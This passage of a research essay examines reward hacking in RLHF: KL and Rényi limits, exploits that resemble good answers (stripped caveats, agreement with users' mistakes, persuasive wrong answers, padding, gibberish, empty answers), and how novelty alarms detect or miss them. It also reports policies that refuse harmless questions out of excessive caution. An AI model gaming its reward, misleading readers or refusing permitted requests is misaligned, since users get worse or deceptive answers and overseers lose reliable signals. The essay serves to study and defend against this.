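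$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

After $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further can't raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The best true score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy on noiseless labels, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. If a reward model's data supports 6 nats of optimization, a developer who applies 10 takes on the risk of the last 4 for little or no benefit.

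### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL budget offers no such protection if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while its answers are no better than the reference policy's.

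Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before, increases its average score by more than 10 with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces scores above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers, the average still rises by more than 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. This happens because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes these answers. Each time the target score grows tenfold, the policy needs to reach it only a tenth as often, while the divergence per extreme answer rises by just a few nats.

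The theorem is about reward scores, so it doesn't by itself imply great harm. If 1% of answers become useless and each can do only limited damage, the total harm is limited. But if losses are also heavy-tailed, as they might be for an assistant with access to a company's bank account, the same construction can make average harm arbitrarily large with only a tiny KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also expect a policy under a fixed KL limit to raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, while the quality of its other answers declines.

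A novelty alarm can catch this case more easily than padding. The policy is near the reference policy on average, so a chart of KL divergence during training would look normal. But each exploited answer in the first example is 10 million times more likely than before, so an alarm that checks the density ratio of individual answers would flag it immediately.

Another remedy is to change how the penalty measures distance. KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 is the log of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios dominate it. In the two examples it is 11.5 and 16.1 nats, compared with 0.15 and 0.0024 for KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a Rényi budget keeps the average score finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. They tested this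 by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on reward scores raised to powers as high as 10, which exaggerates extremes but keeps the ranking. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and a stronger reward model in better agreement than KL did.

The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) show that best-of-n's Rényi divergence of any order from the reference policy is at most $\log n$. Best-of-n therefore already limits the loss to at most n times the reference policy's, however heavy the tails are.

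Developers can also bound the reward itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the answer to a reference answer, which always lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe they describe, but warn that it can hide how much is at stake. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

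Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and results on two open reward models may not apply to others.

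Light-tailed errors can still cause damage, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that they do no lasting damage if they are independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall in practice, probably because errors depend on quality. Gui and colleagues work out a case in which scores follow a bell curve around true quality but vary more at some quality levels than at others. As n grows, best-of-n converges on the quality level with the most variable scores. If the worst answers are the hardest to score, it ends up selecting the worst answers. One simulated reward model that failed in this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

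### Long training and losses nobody measured

The factor of n applies to one round of best-of-n. Some developers train a new model on the answers that best-of-n returned, and repeating this multiplies the factors. Three rounds of best-of-16 can make an answer 4,096 times as likely as it was under the original policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no fixed factor, and more training can undo earlier gains. In a science run in *Rubric Dropout*, the gold measure of quality fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5% within 600 steps.

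Even for one round, the limit is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of the reference policy's loss. If reviewers read 10,000 reference answers and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Best-of-16 could raise that to 0.5%, and best-of-1,000 to 26%. The estimate also has to come from the right prompts, because a test set about headaches doesn't measure how often the policy gets drug interactions wrong.

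Testing best-of-n directly can also miss errors that matter only at larger n. Suppose two reward models behave identically except on the highest-scoring share $\delta$ of reference answers, and quality ranges from 0 to 1. Gui and colleagues prove that the average quality of best-of-n answers differs between the two by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which is the formula for the alarm cap with $\delta$ in place of $a$. If one reward model is badly wrong about the top 0.01% of answers, the difference with 32 candidates is at most 0.3 percentage points, too small for most tests to detect. With 10,000 candidates, it can reach 63 points. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest n tested.

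A larger sample doesn't help if the people who check the answers overlook the error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reference answers leave out the kidney warning and the reviewers, who aren't pharmacists, approve them all. They record a loss of zero, so multiplying the recorded loss by n also gives zero. But the true error rate is 1%, and best-of-16 can raise it to 14.9%.

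## Which text exploits read like ordinary good answers, and which do not

A reviewer who isn't a pharmacist may approve an answer that omits a kidney warning, but is unlikely to approve a page of repeated tokens. The objection's second premise is that most reward exploits are like the missing warning, in that they are close to familiar answers. Researchers have documented both kinds of exploit and many in between. They have usually measured how reward models and readers respond to exploits, and rarely how far the exploits are from familiar answers. The evidence is therefore better on whether exploits resemble familiar answers in surface form or to human readers than on whether they are close in embedding space or by density ratio.

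### Wrong answers that readers accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In their main task, QuALITY, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model fitted to judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. 35 experienced readers, who had the story and three minutes per question, decided which answer was right. In a separate task, ten students had ten minutes to check each of a model's solutions to programming problems from the APPS dataset.

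Training raised readers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. The table shows how often readers approved wrong answers.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

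The increases that the paper highlights, 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, are percentage points.

The untrained model's wrong answers also contained invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some of the arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's wrong answers contained plausible invented statistics and consistent arguments. Optimization therefore made wrong answers look more like good ones to a human reader, which is the opposite of the change a novelty alarm depends on.

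In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that the training setup had caused much of this effect. Neither QuALITY reward model received the story. The policy received only a fragment, which left about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. A policy without the necessary text can't earn reward by answering correctly, so it learns to write answers that sound right.

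For the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reran the training after giving both models the full story, switching to a newer Llama model and adding step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model. They found a milder version of the problem on APPS, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

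Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say truncation is common in practice and people with limited time can't check a long document either. The second point also applies beyond stories. A labeler without medical training who compares two answers about lisinopril is in much the same position as a reward model that wasn't given the story. Together, the two studies suggest that training produces persuasive wrong answers when the grader can't check the facts, and is much less likely to when the grader can. Neither study estimates how many real training runs fall into each group.

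*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in milder kinds of misleading text. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the evaluator's top rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). All four are common in human writing, so none would look strange in a chat assistant's answer.

### Pairs written to be near

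*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of answers. The bad answer in each pair keeps the good one's length, structure and register and adds one flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce the flaw, and law students checked the results. The bad answers in these pairs have on average 1% more words than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an existing collection of difficult general-purpose pairs.

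On the 967 held-out test pairs, eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The most damaging flaw was hedge stripping, the removal of warranted caveats. In hedge-stripping pairs, the good answer scored higher only 60% of the time on average, and 21.4% of the time with one 3-billion-parameter model. If that pattern held for medical advice, this model would score the ibuprofen answer without its kidney warning above the full answer almost four times in five.

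Liu and colleagues deliberately wrote the bad answers to resemble good ones in surface form, and most human readers would probably find them similar too. The bad answers have no density ratio, because no policy learned to write them. The benchmark shows that such near exploits exist and that reward models wrongly reward them, but not how common they are among the exploits that arise in training.

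In the general-purpose group whose errors arose naturally, the good answer won 88% to 95% of the time, so the deliberately written flaws are harder to detect on average than ordinary mistakes. This high win rate is only partly reassuring, because optimization selects for whichever mistakes earn high scores. If a reward model ranks the good answer above 90% of ordinary errors, best-of-n and reinforcement learning will concentrate on the other 10%.

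Liu and colleagues also reduced the failures by editing the reward models. They estimated the directions in which a reward model's representation moves between good and bad answers, then removed the effect of those directions on the final score. On the kinds of flaw they targeted, the good answer scored higher than the bad one 21.1 percentage points more often. The representations must therefore contain some trace of the flaws, even though the surface form barely changes. A novelty detector could still miss that trace among ordinary variation.

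### Length, lists, flattery and caution

Many exploits exaggerate something that good answers also do. A numbered list helps with a recipe, and a sentence of encouragement is normal. A reader notices when a model formats every answer as a list or calls every question brilliant, but there is no clear point at which the habit becomes strange.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured several such habits by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Reward models gave the higher score to the version with more list structure 89.5% of the time and to the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. For vague answers and needless jargon, the rate exceeded 50%.

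For lists it was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too, so a high score for a list is often deserved by the labelers' standard. But the human preference was milder than the reward models'. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data used list formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. The two percentages come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests how a modest human preference can turn into a rule that a policy can exploit.

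With some newer reward models, a policy can exploit length by writing less instead of more. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to school math problems with two kinds of correct answer, one averaging 171 words and the other padded to 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. A policy trained against one of these newer models might cut filler, but it might also cut useful content, such as the sentence about kidneys. The resulting short answer is harder to recognize as an exploit than five paragraphs of repetition.

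Hedging has a similar effect on scores. Putting a hedge before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Exploiting this bias requires changing only a few words.

Current reward models seem better at resisting the opposite fault, over-caution. RewardHackBench includes pairs in which one answer replaces substance with safety disclaimers. Reward models preferred the good answer in 87% of these pairs on average, and the weakest model did so in 64%. Mild over-caution reads like prudence, but an answer that consists only of warnings is obviously unhelpful.

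Flattery can mean agreeing with a user's mistake. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model got right by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models scored agreement with the mistake highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Such an answer may be "yes" followed by a fluent explanation, and the user who made the mistake is the person least likely to notice it. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because the reference policy already agrees with some mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how optimizing with such a penalty can make that agreement more frequent.

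Reward models can also give higher scores to answers that are more typical of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, then compared this with its reward. The relationship was weak on average, but for some pairs of reward model and language model the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. If the correlation is positive and the language model is the reference policy, optimization may make answers more typical of that policy. A detector based on perplexity would then rate answers as more familiar after optimization than before it.

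### Exploits that show only in bulk

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless exploit that reached the company's products. One reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, answers with these words scored higher than answers to the same problems without them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common in ChatGPT's answers. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

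A single goblin metaphor is ordinary whimsy, so someone reading one answer would have no reason to object. OpenAI found the pattern by counting words after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and traced the cause only several model versions later. A density-ratio alarm with a threshold of 100 would probably have missed the pattern too, because the increase was only 2.75 times.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports one of the few direct checks for strange text after training, in which a language model graded batches of answers for odd tokens and repeated stylistic patterns. Llama models rarely produced odd tokens, and the grader mostly found stock openings and closings, such as starting with "Certainly". Nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model began with "Unfortunately" and continued with a stock phrase. Many of these answers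 were truthful, so the template was a way to earn reward regardless of content. Because each opening is normal by itself, the problem is visible only across a whole batch.

Some exploits are easy to miss until the answer is compared with a better one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied medical consultation models trained against a rubric. Their rubric scores rose, but two language models that judged the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained policy, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

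Other exploits escape detection only because the grader checks for the wrong thing. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation it required, and the grader could still give them high scores. A person looking for the derivation would immediately notice that it was missing, but someone skimming the answer might miss the omission as easily as the grader.

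An answer can also be excellent but answer a different question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question from math problems changed reward scores little. Replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, had more effect, so the reward models did not ignore the question entirely. But in RewardHackBench, answers to a related but different request often scored higher than the good answer. If the question about lisinopril and ibuprofen received a correct explanation of how to treat a child's fever, the person who asked would see the problem immediately. A novelty detector that represents only the answer would rate it as familiar, because the reference policy often writes such explanations.

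### Gibberish and empty answers

Some exploits read nothing like ordinary good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports optimized gibberish with average scores of +33.6 and +43.8 from a leading reward model. The same model gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average of +17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so text did not score highly just for being strange.

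Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 26 points implies that only about one labeler in 260 billion would choose the GPT-5 answer over the gibberish. Adding a list or a compliment is unlikely to raise the score that much. Far exploits can therefore raise the score much more than near ones, and a policy that maximized the score without restriction would use them.

Ordinary training has two protections against gibberish. The first is that it starts from a fluent policy, which almost never produces gibberish, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers the policy produces. Small steps toward gibberish are also unlikely to raise the reward, because random tokens score so badly. The second is the KL penalty, which Zhang and colleagues did not apply in their search.

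Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.05 points per nat, and that a string of 500 gibberish tokens has probability $e^{-5000}$ under the reference policy, or 10 nats per token. A policy that always writes this string gains 26 points but incurs a penalty of $0.05 \times 5000 = 250$. If the reference policy already pads one answer in ten, the penalty for padding every answer is only 0.12 points, so padding that raises the score by 0.5 is still a net gain.

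Repetition weakens this protection. If the gibberish repeats a few fragments, most of its tokens after the first repeats are easy to predict and add little to the penalty. If the whole string has a negative log-probability of 100 nats instead of 5,000, the penalty is 5 points and the gibberish comes out 21 points ahead. Nearly all the protection then comes from the fluent starting policy, which will not produce a string with a probability of $e^{-100}$ by accident. That protection holds only if no gradual path leads from fluent answers to the string, and nobody can check every path in advance.

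*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run without an attacker in which the policy collapsed into producing stock opening phrases with no solution after them. The grader, a 72-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct answer, consistently accepted these responses. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and KL divergence surged.

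Many ordinary solutions begin with such a phrase, so the policy only had to stop early and didn't need unusual words. Suppose the reference policy stops early once in 10,000 answers and solves 30% of its problems, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. Always stopping early then raises the average reward by 0.7 and adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.46 points at the same $\beta$. A run that samples 230,000 answers would also produce the exploit about 23 times by chance. The KL penalty makes exploits far from the reference policy less attractive, but it can't exclude one that combines a small penalty with a large reward.

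An alarm or a chart of answer length should easily catch this collapse. But the collapse also means that the share of near exploits depends on how hard a developer optimizes. Light optimization mostly makes the model's existing habits more common. With a weak penalty, a long run, or repeated resets of the reference policy, the same reward model may lead to exploits that are obviously not good answers.

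### Whether "mostly" is justified

The table classifies some of these exploits by three of the four senses of "near". It leaves out embedding space because these studies did not measure how far the answers were from familiar ones. Where a study gives no figure, the entry is a judgment based on the study's description of the answers.

| Exploit | Surface form | Density ratio | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
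| Persuasive argument for a wrong answer | Near | Unknown | Near under time pressure |
| Stripped hedge | Near | Undefined in RewardHackBench | Near |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Near | Probably near | Near to that user |
| Goblin metaphor | Near | Near | Near alone, far in bulk |
| Stock opening on every answer | Near | Unknown | Near alone, far in bulk |
| Good answer to another question | Near | Unknown | Far |
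| Opening phrase with no solution | Far | Far | Far |
| Optimized gibberish | Far | Far | Far |

A list of kinds does not show how often each occurs. One kind of near exploit could be more common than all the others combined, or almost absent. No census of reward exploits in text exists. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven datasets of reward hacking, but those datasets reflect what researchers chose to collect. Miao and colleagues labeled exploited answers to test their alarm. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across models, but in tool-use tasks, which differ from written advice.

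Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closest to a count in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with another language model grading each answer against a rubric. Every 25 steps, they asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With a weak grader, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

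A language model described why each of the 53,447 undeserved credits collected had happened. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion; in 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had not stated; and in 29.4%, the grader accepted too loose a match. One subgroup, 16.6% of the total, had the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. A missing kidney warning could belong in this subgroup. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more of the same kinds of error rather than stranger ones.

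These descriptions fit fluent, relevant answers that fall short, which supports the premise as it applies to surface form and hurried readers. But the categories classify the grader's mistakes and give little information about how the answers read. They also count criteria, so one bad answer can be counted several times. Optimization did not cause all of the mistakes, since the weak grader had already given undeserved credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria when it scored the untrained policy.

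*ContextRL* (2026) counts only one kind of exploit, answers that reach the right final result through faulty reasoning. In a training epoch of about 230,000 answers to questions about images and text, 20,600 (8.9%) were of this kind, and a grader that checks only the result would reward all of them. Near exploits can therefore be common, but without a count of the other kinds in the same run, we can't tell whether they make up most exploits.

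The known examples are also a biased sample, because people report the exploits they notice, and those tend to be the conspicuous ones. Suppose a policy produces 100 subtle exploits and 20 obvious ones, and reviewers approve 65% of the subtle ones, about the rate at which readers approved wrong story answers after training. The reviewers find 35 subtle exploits and all 20 obvious ones, so 64% of the exploits they report are subtle, when the true share is 83%.

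Deliberate searches can be biased the other way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for biases in one reward model by explaining its scores for 50 pairs of answers, and found candidates such as redundant elaboration and prestigious language. This kind of search can only find exploits that resemble the answers it starts from, so it would not have found the gibberish.

When training starts from a fluent policy and the KL penalty works, the evidence still makes it more likely than not that most exploits resemble ordinary good answers, both in surface form and to a hurried reader. The evidence that they are also close in density ratio is weaker, because a fluent exploit can become hundreds of times more common during training, and hardly any of these studies report the ratio.

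A fair count would start with random samples of answers from many training runs, including abandoned ones. Experts with enough time and reference material would decide which answers are exploits, without knowing which policy wrote them or what score they received. Researchers would then record each exploit's position in all four senses, using the same reference answers throughout. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that reports of reward hacking should state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs and the rule for what counts as an exploit.

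How common far exploits are depends on whether one counts answers or runs. Suppose developers carry out 100 runs and sample 10,000 answers from each. One run collapses into gibberish, and in each of the other 99, 3% of the answers are subtle exploits. Far exploits then make up about 25% of all exploited answers but occur in only 1% of runs. An alarm meant to stop bad training runs would be applied to both kinds. If the developers discard the collapsed run, an alarm that screens answers from released models would be applied only to subtle exploits.

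## Whether exploited answers show up as outliers

Researchers can test the third premise, that a novelty alarm misses most reward exploits, by optimizing a policy, picking out its exploited answers and checking whether a detector flags them. Miao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the premise. Their alarm uses a reward model called InfoRM, and in their tests exploited answers stood out clearly from ordinary ones.

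### How the InfoRM alarm works

InfoRM adds a narrow layer, called an information bottleneck, between a reward model's internal representation of an answer and the score. An encoder describes each answer with 128 or 256 bell curves, each with its own mean and spread. The model draws one random value from each curve, and a small network computes the score from those values, $s$, alone. Training maximizes

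$$\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_c)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y_r)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the usual preference objective. The second is a charge for making the bell curves differ from standard ones with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every answer had those standard curves, $s$ would carry no information about the answer. Training therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the prediction of labelers' choices by enough to cover the charge. A $\beta$ of 0.1 worked best.

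The alarm measures each optimized answer's squared Mahalanobis distance from the reference answers in this compressed space and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal values. With 128 dimensions, reference answers average 128 and only 1% exceed 168, so the alarm flags any answer above 168.

### Four models and fifteen datasets

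Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled the optimized policies' answers as exploited or normal. For every model, exploited answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than reference answers, while normal answers from the same optimized policy stayed close to the reference answers. The large distances were therefore not only due to the general changes in style that optimization brings.

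When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policy over the reference policy also fell late in training. With Llama 2, stopping early in response to this rise produced a much better policy than finishing the run, and a better policy than training with a KL penalty.

### GPT-4 looked for conspicuous faults

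The labeling prompt instructed GPT-4 to mark an answer as exploited if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. The faults in the paper's examples are obvious. In one, a user asks about chinchillas as pets, and the policy refuses on ethical grounds and urges the user to seek help. In another, a user asks how to put out food for wild deer and gets a similar refusal, which ends by repeating "reaching out for help and support" more than a dozen times.

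The ibuprofen answer without its kidney warning has none of these faults, so GPT-4 would probably label it normal. If the alarm also missed it, the plots would show a normal answer close to the reference answers, and the miss would look like a correct result. If the third premise is right, subtle exploits will be among the answers that are labeled normal and sit close to the reference answers. The results are therefore good evidence that the alarm catches conspicuous exploits, but they hardly test it on subtle ones.

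A second experiment gives a hint about subtler faults. Miao and colleagues trained policies with the Mahalanobis distance subtracted from the reward. On prompts that asked for help, training against InfoRM had already removed the exploits that GPT-4 could identify, but the distance penalty still brought a small improvement. On one set of these prompts, GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy in 26% to 32% of comparisons, depending on the model, and the unpenalized one in 19% to 28%. They suggest that the penalty suppressed hidden tendencies to exploit the reward, though it might instead have helped by making training more stable.

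### The result depends on the space

The same approach failed with a standard reward model, whose outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. Miao and colleagues conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's compressed space. A developer who applies Mahalanobis distance to an ordinary reward model therefore can't assume the same results. Within InfoRM's space, Euclidean distance left the exploited and normal answers heavily overlapping, and cosine distance was near zero for all of them.

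Miao and colleagues also prepared the data in two ways that they mention only in footnotes. They passed the representations through an extra mapping, which made exploited answers easier to distinguish, and they removed samples far from the center so that the rest would fit a bell curve better. They don't report how the test performs without these steps. Removing unusual reference answers makes familiar data look more tightly grouped than it is, so the test could flag more than 1% of ordinary answers in use. The paper plots the separation but doesn't give detection rates, so it's unclear how many exploits fall below the threshold.

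### Could compression make a subtle exploit obvious?

A defender of InfoRM can reply that nearness should be measured in the compressed space that the alarm uses, rather than in the text. Deleting the warning about kidneys changes little of the text. But if the compressed space has discarded topic, spelling and most of the wording, the deletion could change much of what remains, which would make it a far shift in that space.

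Miao and colleagues offer some theory that supports this reply. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of its features, and the reward model has estimated the weights with limited error. Then

$$|r_{\text{true}} - r| \;\le\; c \, D_M$$

where $D_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $c$ depends on how precisely the human comparisons determine the weights. A reference answer in 128 dimensions has a distance of about 11.3, and the alarm's threshold is about 13.0. The worst possible error for an unflagged answer is thus only 15% larger than for a typical reference answer.

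This guarantee is weaker than it looks because reference answers rarely come near their worst possible error. Their distance is spread over 128 directions, with only about one standard deviation in the direction where the reward model is most wrong. Optimization can increase that one component without adding much to the total. If the features vary independently, a shift of 3 standard deviations in one direction raises the chance of a flag from 1% to 4%. A shift of 6 raises it to 40%, and a shift of 10 to 99%. The alarm would therefore catch the missing kidney warning half the time only if compression turned it into a shift of more than 6 standard deviations. The guarantee also fails if labelers ignored kidney warnings, because the features may then leave them out.

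An exploit that fools InfoRM itself may be especially hard to catch. InfoRM computes the score only from the compressed features, so a bad answer that scores 1.6 must have features that produce that score, and many good reference answers may have similar features. The most obvious exploits in the tests, repetitive refusals, came from policies trained against a standard reward model, and Miao and colleagues then measured them in InfoRM's space. InfoRM may have given these refusals low scores. If so, using InfoRM as a second reward model would have caught them without any measure of distance.

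### A novelty penalty for best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, got useful novelty scores from an ordinary reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on answers from the reference policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The network's prediction error is the novelty score, since it should be higher for unfamiliar answers. They subtracted this error from the reward before choosing the best of up to 512 answers.

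The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The novelty detector trained only on answers to GSM8K problems.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest reward after the novelty penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
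| Most familiar answer, ignoring reward | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with reward alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%, so the penalty more than made up for the loss. Every candidate came from the reference policy, so the detector picked up differences among answers that the policy already produces. This counts against the third premise, at least for these math problems.

However, the detector may have responded to format rather than faulty reasoning. In the paper's main example, a question says that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but the fluent answer makes the subtle error of halving David's amount. It also omits the marker that the prompt required before the final number. The answer had the highest reward of 1,000 candidates but ranked 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues attribute the answer's high novelty score mainly to the missing marker.

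The BIG-Bench Hard results support the same conclusion. A detector trained only on answers to school math problems has little basis for judging other kinds of reasoning, but choosing the most familiar answer still raised accuracy from 1.7% to 22.1%. Familiar layout is a likely explanation. A test in which every candidate follows the required format would show how much of the improvement depends on layout.

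Yu and colleagues also found that larger prediction networks matched the reward model's features more closely but were worse detectors, because they had learned to predict the features of unfamiliar answers too. Final accuracy was 78% to 80% with the larger networks, compared with 81% to 82% with smaller ones. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network gave at most 74.9%.

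### Two measures called energy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on InfoRM, looked for signs of exploitation inside the policy in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. For each token, they added up the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer and subtracted the same sum for the numbers leaving it. The energy loss of an answer is the average of this difference over all its tokens. It rose during reinforcement learning and was especially high in exploited answers. The pattern appeared in four language models, on both general conversation and summarization.

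A detector based on one number avoids the dilution that affects Mahalanobis distance, but it can miss any fault that leaves that number unchanged. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the limit on how much information an answer can share with its prompt, so high energy loss is a plausible sign of irrelevant or repetitive answers. Ibuprofen advice that omits the kidney warning is just as relevant to the question, so the theory gives no reason to expect a high energy loss. The experiments don't settle whether energy loss detects such omissions, because GPT-4 again labeled the exploits using the earlier InfoRM procedure.

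Penalizing changes in energy loss did improve training. With Llama 3, on a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty in 68% of comparisons and the one trained without it in 12%.

The older energy score is unrelated despite its name. LeVine and colleagues adapted it to reward models in 2023 and tested it on a reward model for English summaries by translating the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated answers and 77% when both were translated. When they edited words at random, detection improved with the number of edits.

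These results are modest for a change as obvious as a new language. Exploits are a worse problem for the score, because higher rewards lower the energy and make a pair of answers look more familiar. Two good answers with rewards of 17.5 each have an energy of −18.2. Replacing one with optimized gibberish that gets a reward of 33.6 lowers the energy to −33.6. The detector would rank the pair with gibberish as more familiar, so it can miss even an extreme exploit.

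### When reward models agree on a bad answer

Another approach is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Suppose three models give a page of gibberish scores of 34, 5 and −3. The wide spread suggests that at least one is wrong. But if labelers tended to choose brisk replies, all three models may have learned the same preference. They might score the shortened ibuprofen answer 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 and the full one 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The spread is the same for both answers, so the ensemble gives no warning.

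*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses ensembles to search for answers that fool a reward model, and acknowledges that the search can miss a bad answer if every model in the ensemble rates it highly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gets an uncertainty estimate from one model instead of several. But a single model trained on the same comparisons can also have low uncertainty about a preference that most labelers shared.

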